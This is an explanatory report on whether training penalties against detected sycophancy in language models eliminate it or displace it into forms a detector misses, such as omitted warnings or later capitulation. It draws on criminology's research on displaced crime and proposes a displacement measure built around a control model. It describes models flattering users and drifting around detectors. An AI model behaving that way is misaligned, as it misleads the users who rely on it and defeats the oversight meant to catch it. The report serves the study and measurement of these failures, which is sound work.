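# Does penalizing detected sycophancy remove it or displace it into subtler forms?

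## What sycophancy is and how models are trained against it

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with, praise or validate its user when it should correct, qualify or resist what the user says. It makes a chat assistant least reliable when the user is mistaken, so developers train against it. This requires a detector, meaning anything that flags a response as sycophantic: a human rater, a second model acting as judge, a benchmark score, or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). Developers then apply a penalty, meaning any training signal that makes flagged responses less likely. The measured rate of sycophancy usually falls, but it is harder to tell whether the behavior has gone or has moved to settings and forms that the detector does not cover.

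The most obvious kind of sycophancy is giving up a correct answer. For example, a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologizes and switches to Sydney when the user objects without giving a reason. Models also mirror users' opinions. Asked whether the government should spend less, a model may say yes to a lifelong conservative and no to a self-described socialist. Models also overpraise work, as when a user submits a business plan with no source of revenue and the model calls it ready for investors. In personal conflicts, they tend to take the user's side. If a man describes a quarrel with his sister, the model blames her, but if she describes the same quarrel, it blames him. A response can even be sycophantic without expressing agreement, if it leaves out a concern that the user needed to hear.

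Agreement itself is not the fault in these cases. If the user objects because the model got the capital wrong, the model should change its answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Its grader first determines whether the user's claim is valid, refuted, contested or impossible to verify, then classifies the response. It also treats strongly challenging a valid claim as an error. A detector that only counted agreement would penalize good answers along with bad ones, and a model could lower its sycophancy score by disagreeing more often.

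Studies differ in what they count as sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's methods in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* and found five ways of measuring the behavior, from invented user biographies to the question "Are you sure?". None of the evaluations they reviewed involved asking people whether the responses seemed sycophantic to them. Two studies that both report a "sycophancy rate" may therefore be measuring different things, which matters a good deal for the dispute over sycophancy's origins.

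### How a model is post-trained

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. The resulting base model continues text but does not behave like an assistant, so developers then post-train it. In supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, they train the model on example answers, written by people or by existing models, until it produces similar ones.

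After this, developers usually collect preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. From many such pairs they can fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response *y* to a prompt *x* a single number *r(x, y)*. The standard method fits the numbers so that

P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = σ(*r(x, y)* − *r(x, y′)*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one three times in four, the fitted difference is ln 3, or about 1.1.

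Reinforcement learning then has the model write responses, scores them with the reward, and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Left unchecked, this can pull the model a long way from sensible text in pursuit of reward, so developers subtract a second term. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

maximize E[*r(x, y)*] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

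Here π is the model being trained, π_base is the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of responses is from the old one. A larger β allows a larger departure. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power β*r*.

For example, suppose the base model endorses a false claim in 20% of its responses, and the reward for endorsing it is ln 3 higher than for not endorsing it. With β = 1, the odds of endorsement triple, and the rate rises from 20% to 43%. With β = 2, the rate rises to 69%. If the base model never endorsed the claim, no reward difference of this kind would make it start.

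Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities acts as an implicit reward. Because training depends only on the contrast within each pair, the model learns how chosen responses differ from rejected ones, including in ways that nobody intended when assembling the data.

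Large developers combine several rewards, and in April 2025 OpenAI got the balance wrong. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, and had noticed a problem by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, the test results looked good and trial users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the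 model felt slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled them. It later promised to add such tests and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Measuring sycophancy before release has since become routine elsewhere too. Anthropic, for example, lists it beside hallucination and misuse in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5.

### Where a detector can enter

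Developers can first act against sycophancy when they choose the training data. They run a judge or a probe over the example answers and preference pairs, then drop or rewrite whatever it flags. This works only if the sycophancy is visible in individual examples.

Developers can also penalize detected sycophancy in the preference labels, by instructing human raters, or a model that stands in for them, to mark down the flattering response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest also rebalancing the preference pairs according to whether the user's claim was valid. They worry that when most users in a dataset are right, the labels favor agreement for good reasons but still teach the model that agreement is rewarded.

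The remaining place to train against sycophancy is in scoring the model's own outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after the GPT-4o episode, the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests on real traffic, the fast version's rate was lower than GPT-4o's by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are large reductions in the sycophancy that the grader recognizes, but neither measurement would capture forms it does not recognize.

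A judge can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values as likely to favor sycophancy and had a model write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even of factual errors. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric and on its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original rubrics and 36.9% under the opposites. The gap was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training.

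Training can score a model's activations as well as its text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) locates a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy. During DPO, the method penalizes the model for relying on that direction when separating chosen from rejected responses. The model may still represent the fact that a response agrees with the user, but the penalty discourages it from preferring the response for that reason.

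### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is usually attributed to human preferences. Raters, like other people, like to hear that they are right, and the reward model inherits this bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization raises the rate of agreement with a false belief exactly when agreement is associated with a higher (exponentially weighted) reward among the base model's responses. Because optimization amplifies the reward's bias toward agreement but does not create it, they trace the bias back to the raters.

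Actual preference data favors agreement less than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three public datasets and compared the share of pairs in which the more agreeable response was preferred with the share in which the less agreeable one was. The first share was larger by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models, and by 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

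This weakens the simple story but doesn't refute it. Shapira's theorem concerns prompts where the user is wrong, not an average over all prompts, and the datasets differ sharply on those prompts. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also audited only the labels and did not train a model on them to see what it would learn.

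In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). They tested each copy for pushback, opinion mirroring and social sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The fine-tuning data also had 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data, and included the datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal sycophancy direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the behavior arises mainly in pre-training and fine-tuning. They acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data was written by other models that had been through preference training themselves. Human preferences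 may therefore have influenced the fine-tuning stage indirectly.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result for OLMo 3, one of the same models. In its test, a user objected after the model answered exam questions correctly. The rate at which the model gave in more than doubled during DPO.

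| Test on OLMo 3 7B | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after escalating rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Validates the user or accepts their framing when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Drops a correct exam answer after the user objects (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |

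Human raters cannot be the direct cause of most of that last increase, which came mainly from pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. Almost none of the pairs contained a user correcting the model on a fact, and none showed the model giving in. But the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and the model trained on these pairs evidently learned the trait from the contrast between them. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell from 35% to 0.6%. This is strong causal evidence that the preference stage is a source of sycophancy, but it doesn't show that human preferences are.

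Distinguishing between kinds of sycophancy resolves part of the disagreement about when it arises in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 published model versions from five lines of development. Every base model shifted its answer toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 versions from 30 lines and found both behaviors before post-training in most of them. However, Huang and Cai used moral stories and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and a model may more easily give up a verdict it did not reach. The boundary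 between pre-training and post-training has also blurred. In OLMo 3, yielding to objections rose sharply when developers mixed instruction-style data into the last part of pre-training.

Huang and Cai find that post-training raises or lowers the overall amount of yielding only modestly, but largely determines which questions a model yields on. Two models built from the same base can therefore have similar average scores but yield on different questions.

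The origin of sycophancy matters because a penalty at the preference stage may leave an earlier source in place. In the invented example above, a penalty that exactly cancels the reward for agreeing brings the model from 43% back only to its starting rate of 20%. Shapira and colleagues likewise derive an agreement penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. A heavier penalty can reduce sycophancy further, but the KL term grows as it does.

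A penalty may also miss a source of sycophancy within the preference stage itself. Fel and colleagues worked with the same OLMo 3 data as Blank's group, and their judge flagged fewer than 1% of the responses as sycophantic. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs or penalizing individual answers did little more than gentler training would have. The penalty on internal reliance worked on models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. It kept sycophancy at its pre-DPO level while the model still gained the skills that DPO teaches, but it did not remove the sycophancy acquired earlier. Anyone who later finds such a model flattering users on a topic the penalty didn't cover has to work out whether the penalty moved the behavior there or never affected it.

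## What criminology found about displaced crime

Police face the same difficulty when they find crime next to an area they have just cleaned up. In the mid-1980s, officers in Newport News, Virginia, shut down a street-corner marijuana market, and some of them believed that the dealers had moved to a nearby corner. Other officers looked more closely and found that the nearby dealers sold heroin, that none of them had worked at the marijuana market, and that their market was the older of the two. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, part of a manual for crime analysts, attributes the mistake to selective perception, because complaints about marijuana had made the police pay more attention to other drug dealing too. The heroin market was residue, meaning crime outside the targeted area that the crackdown neither raised nor lowered. Criminologists call it displacement only when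 the prevention effort causes crime to move.

### Five ways for crime to move

In 1976 Thomas Reppetto distinguished five forms of displacement, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of crime (Andresen, *Displacement*, 2010). The table pairs each form with a counterpart in a language model. Four of the crime examples come from Hesseling's review of 55 studies, in *Displacement*. The pickpocket example comes from *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing by the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN). The sycophancy examples are invented.

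| Form | In crime | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Detroit imposed a night curfew on juveniles, and the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13% to 22%. | Penalized for agreeing in its first reply, a model corrects the user there but gives in more often later in the conversation. |
| Spatial | Four London Underground stations installed cameras, and some theft and robbery moved to stations without them, especially the nearest. | Penalized for endorsing false medical claims, a model endorses more false legal claims. |
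| Target | New York introduced exact fares on buses. Bus robberies fell by 98%, while the annual growth in subway robberies doubled from 46% to 92%. | Penalized for endorsing users' factual claims, a model overpraises their plans. |
| Tactical | London post offices put screens between cashiers and customers, and some robbers switched to threatening staff with guns through the screen. | Penalized for open agreement, a model leaves out its objections instead. |
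| Offense | Police patrol busy places, and pickpockets turn to shoplifting. | Penalized for flattery, a model starts contradicting users who are right. |

These forms often occur together. Hesseling gives the example of a burglar who moves to a new neighborhood, uses new tactics and works at a different time of day. A model could likewise stop endorsing false medical claims and start failing to mention flaws in business plans, changing topic, target and method at once. The classification is therefore more useful as a list of places to look for displacement than as a set of separate categories.

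Arresting a drug dealer may leave a profitable corner free for someone else. The criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease counted this as a sixth form of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* instead calls it offender replacement, and limits displacement to changes that offenders make so they can keep offending. The AI counterpart of offender replacement is users leaving a stricter model for a more flattering one. Those users may receive as much flattery as before, even though the penalty worked as intended on the model they left. Tests of that model cannot detect this, because the flattery now comes from a different model.

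Displacement can also leave people better off. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls it benign when the displaced crime is less serious, less frequent or less damaging to the community. If a project prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 in another, there are still 50 fewer overall. Displacement is malign when it makes matters worse. One study in Hesseling's review reported that after German banks improved their security, some robbers began using firearms and taking hostages, while others turned to businesses such as drugstores and used more violence. If a model stopped endorsing a user's plan to quit medication and overpraised the user's poems instead, the displacement would be benign. It could be malign if the model stopped agreeing openly but left out a medical warning, since the user would have no sign that anything was missing.

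### Why offenders move or stop

Pessimists thought that locks and patrols could only move crime around. Gabor's *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981) linked this view to a "hydraulic model" of crime, in which biological, psychological or social pressures compel people to offend, so blocking one outlet diverts the pressure to another. A related argument was that addicts and professional criminals need a certain income and will get it somehow.

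Andresen sets out what would have to be true for this to happen. Offenders would need to commit a fixed amount of crime, much as a diabetic needs a fixed amount of insulin whatever the price. They would have to be willing to change their habits and have suitable alternatives. They would also have to respond rationally to risk and reward, since otherwise they would carry on as before. But this last assumption undermines the conclusion, because if offenders respond to risk and reward, some of them will stop when the risk is high enough or the reward low enough.

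It isn't clear how many scholars ever held the hydraulic view in its pure form. In *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, Barnes searched the previous 15 years of literature for its defenders and found it stated mainly by people who were refuting it.

Rational choice theory, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke applied to displacement in the 1980s, predicts that offenders will move only when the new crime is worth the risk and effort. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, whether they move depends largely on how motivated they are, how well they know the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are close at hand. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local market is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Offenders who do move tend to choose nearby places, similar targets and methods they already know.

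Some of the best evidence against a fixed drive concerns suicide. In *Crime As Opportunity*, a British government study from the mid-1970s, Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues cite figures from Birmingham, where the suicide rate fell by 45% between 1963 and 1969 as household gas became much less toxic. Deaths from gas fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, and violent methods did not become more common. They allow that some people may have tried other methods and survived because hospitals had become better at reviving them. Even so, a change in opportunity alone greatly affected behavior that most people attribute to strong inner motives.

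The results of interviews with offenders are more mixed. In one study that Hesseling reviewed, researchers interviewed 128 imprisoned burglars. Of those who had ever had to abandon a burglary, 43% said they then committed the crime elsewhere, 41% said they gave up, and the rest said it depended. In a Dutch study, 72% of burglars who had failed to get into a house chose another target. Prisoners are probably more committed to crime than other offenders, so these figures may overstate how often offenders in general switch targets.

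Two crackdowns on street prostitution in London show how much displacement depends on people's commitment to the work. In Finsbury Park, road closures and intensive policing almost ended the trade, with little sign that it had moved. Many of the women there were only marginally committed to the work, and some came in by train for the day. A similar program elsewhere in London pushed the trade to other streets and hours, because the women there were much more committed.

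### When the benefits spread

Prevention can also reduce crime that it does not target. Clarke and Weisburd named this effect in their 1994 paper *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* and argued that researchers had overlooked it because they were preoccupied with displacement. In their account, offenders may be unsure how far the added risk extends, or may come to believe that the rewards are no longer worth the effort.

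A bus company in northern England, for instance, fitted real or dummy cameras to five of its 80 double-deckers, publicized them on television and sent staff to talk to schoolchildren. Vandalism fell across the whole fleet. Most children apparently thought that most buses had cameras, or did not know which ones did. An electronics retailer in New Jersey began counting its camcorders and video recorders every day to keep employees from stealing them. Thefts of those items stopped, and thefts of uncounted goods such as car stereos also fell. In both cases, people overestimated the measure's reach, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes as a general pattern.

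A benefit that depends on a mistaken belief may not last. In 1965 New York more than doubled its transit police and put the extra officers on the subway between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Robberies fell sharply both day and night, but after about eight months they began to rise again, much faster in the daytime, when the extra officers were off duty.

### What the reviews found

Hesseling found no displacement in 22 of the 55 studies, and six of those 22 reported a diffusion of benefits. The other 33 found some displacement, but none found that all of the prevented crime had moved.

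Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers carried out a larger review, published in 2009. They collected more than 200 evaluations of situational prevention, which makes crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender. Of these, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, often for several forms at once. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives these results:

| Form | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
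|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The near tie in the bottom row depends on the spatial results, though people often cite it as evidence that benefits spread as often as crime moves. Among the other 300 examinations, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in only 17%. So the reassuring finding is mostly about neighboring places. It is weaker for changes of method, which researchers had examined only 49 times. A model's switch from open agreement to omission would be a change of method.

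The percentages also do not measure how much crime moved. Two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the results as a general guide. Only 13 studies had the data to compare the size of the spatial effects with that of the original reduction. In those studies, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

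*Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies of policing in particular areas. Sixteen of these had before-and-after counts for a treated area, a nearby area and a separate control area, so their effect sizes could be pooled in a meta-analysis. On average, crime and disorder fell significantly in the treated areas. Any increase nearby was too small to distinguish from chance, and a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls nearby, was more likely.

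A study can miss an increase that occurred. Andresen imagines a square of nine neighborhoods, with ten crimes a month in the middle one and five in each of the others. A project halves crime in the middle, and the five missing crimes reappear, one each in five of the surrounding neighborhoods. Displacement is total, but no neighborhood has gained more than one crime, which is well within normal variation. Barnes adds that many of the studies covered too few crimes to detect a shift and that successful projects are more likely to reach publication. Offenders may also switch to crimes that are rarely detected, such as internet fraud. Conversely, Hesseling warns that researchers may blame a project for an increase that had other causes.

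### The steering locks

The best-known case of displacement in these reviews began in January 1971, when British manufacturers started fitting steering column locks to all new cars, leaving older cars unprotected. Mayhew and colleagues sampled records from London's 23 main divisional police stations for 1969 and 1973. For each station and year, they took the last 20 cars recorded as stolen, or all of them if there were fewer, and the last 20 recorded as taken without the owner's permission.

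Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the stolen cars sampled in 1969 but only 5.1% in 1973, when all cars of that age had locks. Over the same period, their share of cars on the road rose slightly, from 34% to 37%. Thieves were still taking new vehicles that lacked comparable protection. Among stolen motorcycles and commercial vehicles, the share of new models rose from 19% to 22.5%. Mayhew and colleagues estimated that the risk to a new car had fallen to about a third, while the risk to an older car had nearly doubled.

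Car thefts rose steeply over this period. Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* gives a national figure for 1973 that is 42% higher than for 1969. In London, vehicle theft and unauthorized taking were some 80% higher in 1974 than in 1970. These figures contradict the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, which describes the overall rate as roughly constant. A constant rate would suggest that thefts had simply moved from new cars to old ones.

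This makes it harder to say how much crime the locks displaced. For every 100 thefts nationally in 1969, there were 142 in 1973. If the London shares held nationally, thefts of new cars fell from 21 to about 7, while thefts of older cars rose from 79 to 135. Even if all 14 missing thefts moved to older cars, they would explain only a quarter of the increase of 56. Displacement could account for more, because thefts of new cars would probably have risen too without the locks. But there was no comparable city without locks to show how much thefts of older cars would have risen anyway. Mayhew and colleagues attributed only part of the extra risk to displacement.

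Mayhew and colleagues expected the locks to work better as unprotected cars became rare. Webb's later figures partly support this. Between 1980 and 1990, the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales rose only from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles, while thefts from inside vehicles more than doubled, from 154 to 319. A growing share of stolen vehicles was never recovered, which suggests that the locks had deterred joyriders more than professionals. Some thieves may have switched from stealing cars to stealing their contents, but Webb also points to better reporting and more attractive car stereos as reasons for the rise in thefts from vehicles.

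West Germany required anti-theft devices on old cars as well as new ones by mid-1962. Mayhew and colleagues reported that car thefts then fell by 62%, but Webb found that the earlier figures had included motorcycles and the later ones had not. On a consistent count, thefts of all motor vehicles were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. Car theft stayed relatively low for decades, but thefts of mopeds and motorcycles rose sharply and made up 70% of the total by 1980. These thefts may have partly replaced car thefts, because the slowest mopeds were exempt from the rule and thieves could wheel or lift a locked machine away.

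In 1980 Germany began fining motorcyclists who rode without a helmet, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, was easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 that year to about 50,000 in 1986. Over the same period, car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts were slightly lower in 1986 than in 1980. At most a small fraction of the prevented thefts could have moved to other vehicles.

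### Bogotá

The largest test of displacement in these sources gives less reason for optimism. In 2016 Bogotá tried hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on the streets with the most crime. For *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. Earlier studies of hot-spot policing typically had fewer than 30 hot spots per group.

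In the experiment described in the working paper (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), patrol time on 756 streets rose from 92 minutes a day to 169. To look for displacement, the team tracked crime on nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 meters of the experimental ones. The two programs together prevented an estimated 100 crimes on the treated streets, but crime in the city as a whole rose by an estimated 800, or 2%, because very small increases on tens of thousands of nearby streets added up. Neither estimate was statistically significant, so the experiment did not establish that the programs made crime worse. But the results in the published version rule out a citywide reduction of more than 2%.

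Adding up the effects on treated and nearby streets, Blattman and colleagues estimated that property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. They suggest that a thief who finds police on one street will try another, whereas someone in a rage may calm down before finding another chance to attack. They also cite a large trial in Medellín that found small direct effects and no spread of benefits.

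These results weaken the assumption that benefits usually spread to nearby streets, because smaller studies could easily have missed increases as slight as those in Bogotá. They fit rational choice theory quite well, since property crime is the kind offenders can most easily plan and repeat elsewhere. They do not support the hydraulic theory, which would predict displacement of violent crime too.

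### Where the analogy breaks down

These percentages can't be used as estimates for language models, because the mechanism is different. A burglar who finds an alarm on one house can decide to look for another. A model in training doesn't need a plan to get around a penalty. If leaving out a warning still earns a high reward when open agreement no longer does, training can make the omission more common.

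Even so, the factors that govern displacement in crime have rough equivalents in training. A familiar alternative corresponds to a response that the model already gives some of the time and that still earns reward. Effort corresponds to the KL penalty for moving far from the starting model. An offender's loss of motivation has no obvious equivalent, unless training changes how the model responds to users' beliefs in general.

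A model also differs from a city in that one set of weights produces all its answers, whether about medicine, poetry or tax law, so a change made for one topic can directly alter the others. Diffusion in crime often depends on offenders misjudging how far a measure reaches, but diffusion in a model doesn't require this. For instance, Blank and colleagues' label swap reduced yielding to objections even though the training pairs almost never showed a user correcting the model. Harmful changes can spread in the same way. Developers also have no equivalent of the police's street map to show which topics or habits are close together for a model.

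Finally, nothing requires the total amount of sycophancy to stay the same. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt always add up to 100%, so making one response less likely makes others more likely. Suppose a model openly agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, lets it pass without comment 20% of the time, and corrects it 40% of the time. If a penalty eliminates open agreement and leaves the relative odds of the other two responses unchanged, the model will let the claim pass 33% of the time and correct it 67% of the time. Some sycophancy has been displaced into silence, but the total has fallen from 60% to 33%. If the training also makes the model more willing to correct false claims, silence may become less common as well.

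## How to measure displacement in a trained model

Criminologists compare the crime a project displaced with the crime it prevented by counting crimes in three areas. Area A is where the police intervene. Area B, the buffer, is where displaced crime would most likely appear. Area C, the control, resembles A but is unaffected by the intervention, so it shows how crime would have changed without it.

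The buffer can't also serve as the control. *Consider geographical and temporal displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives an example in which crime falls from 100 to 75 in the treated area and rises from 100 to 110 next door. An evaluator who uses the neighboring area as the control will assume that crime in the treated area would also have risen by 10, and will credit the project with preventing 35 crimes. If the ten extra crimes had moved there from the treated area, the project prevented only 15. The Center's *Be alert to unexpected benefits* explains the opposite mistake, which a diffusion of benefits causes. If the project also reduced crime in the control area, it looks less effective than it was.

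### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced a way to put a number on displacement in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). Their weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) is

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0).

Each letter stands for the number of crimes in that area, with 0 for the period before the intervention and 1 for after. Dividing by C removes changes that affected the whole city. The bottom of the fraction is negative if crime in A fell relative to the control, and the top is positive if crime in B rose relative to it.

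According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a quotient above 0 indicates diffusion and one below 0 indicates displacement. At −0.5, the rise in the buffer cancels half of the gain in A. Below −1, displacement outweighs the gain.

These readings hold only if crime fell in A, since otherwise there was no prevented crime to move. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) gives two examples of how misleading the quotient can be when crime didn't fall. In the winter of 2004–05, police in Camden, New Jersey, added patrols in a small high-crime area for seven weeks. Violent crime there rose by 7.7%, about as much as in the rest of the city, while in the buffer it fell by 53.8%. Because the denominator was almost zero, the quotient was −108.5, which would mean enormous displacement into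 the buffer, even though violence there had fallen. For vehicle crime, both the target area and the buffer did worse than the rest of the city, so the numerator and denominator were both positive. The quotient was 2.3, which looks like strong diffusion.

The quotient also doesn't show how many crimes a project prevented. For this, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the total net effect (TNE):

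TNE = (A0 · C1/C0 − A1) + (B0 · C1/C0 − B1).

A0 · C1/C0 is the number of crimes we would expect in A if crime there had followed the same trend as in the control. Subtracting the actual number gives the crimes prevented in A, and the second bracket does the same for B. Multiplying the top and bottom of the WDQ by −C1 shows that it equals the second bracket divided by the first. The total net effect is therefore the gain in A times (1 + WDQ), which is why −1 is the break-even point.

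A project in a run-down neighborhood in Lancashire, England, illustrates the arithmetic. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. Without the project, the target area would have had about 214 crimes and the buffer about 184. The project therefore prevented about 104 crimes in the target area and 27 in the buffer, or 131 in all. The WDQ is 27/104, or 0.26. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* prints 0.411 for the same counts, which is an arithmetic error.

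### A control model in place of a control area

Bowers and Johnson designed the quotient for burglary. The adaptation to language models below is original to this report, not an established method. Area A becomes a set of test prompts of the kind the penalty covered, such as prompts containing false medical claims. Area B becomes a buffer set of prompts the penalty did not cover. These are similar enough to the penalized cases that displaced sycophancy might appear in the model's responses to them.

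Area C has no direct counterpart. All topics share the same weights, so training can affect even unrelated ones. For example, training unrelated to safety can change how a model handles harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case tested.

The control therefore has to be a control model, meaning a copy that goes through the same training without the penalty. It takes over the job of the product A0 · C1/C0, because its answers show directly how sycophantic the model would have been without the penalty. The formulas become

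WDQ = (B penalized − B control) / (A penalized − A control)

net gain = (A control − A penalized) + (B control − B penalized),

where each term is the number of sycophantic answers per 1,000 prompts. In one respect this is a better comparison than criminologists can make. The police can't run the same winter in the same neighborhood twice, but a developer can train the same model twice and give both versions the same prompts.

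The model as it was before training is a poor substitute for a control model. For example, Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 dropped correct answers far more often after ordinary DPO. Suppose a developer had added a penalty on flattery to that stage, and the rate had still risen by the same amount. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that flattery had turned into capitulation. A control model trained without the penalty would show the same rise, so the developer could conclude that the penalty had no effect on dropped answers and classify them as residue.

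Both models also need the same pre-training and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trace most sycophancy to these stages, so differences there could make the models differ for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

A penalty may also do little more than make training gentler, as with some of the interventions that Fel and colleagues tried. A second control, which receives the same number of penalties but on randomly chosen answers, can check for this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach in an experiment where a model judges whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem is correct. Each training prompt has a label for how readily the evaluator rewards agreement. One comparison model is trained without labels and another with shuffled labels, which have the same form but no longer match the evaluator. If the model with accurate labels does better than both, the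 meaning of the labels must be responsible.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer penalizes agreement with false medical claims and uses unsound personal plans as the buffer. These are the invented results, in sycophantic answers per 1,000 prompts:

| | Control model | Penalized model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false medical claims | 400 | 100 | −300 |
| B: unsound personal plans | 200 | 260 | +60 |

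The WDQ is 60/(−300), or −0.2, so the rise in the buffer cancels a fifth of the gain. That leaves 300 − 60 = 240 fewer sycophantic answers across the two sets of 1,000 prompts. A developer who tested only medical claims would report a 75% drop in sycophancy and miss the rise in the buffer.

But the test contained equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, and real traffic may not. Suppose users ask about personal plans ten times as often as they make false medical claims. For every 1,000 medical conversations there are then 10,000 about plans, and the penalty prevents 300 sycophantic answers in the first group but adds 600 in the second. Users receive more sycophantic answers overall, even though the WDQ is still −0.2. At that WDQ, the two effects cancel when the buffer has five times as much traffic as A.

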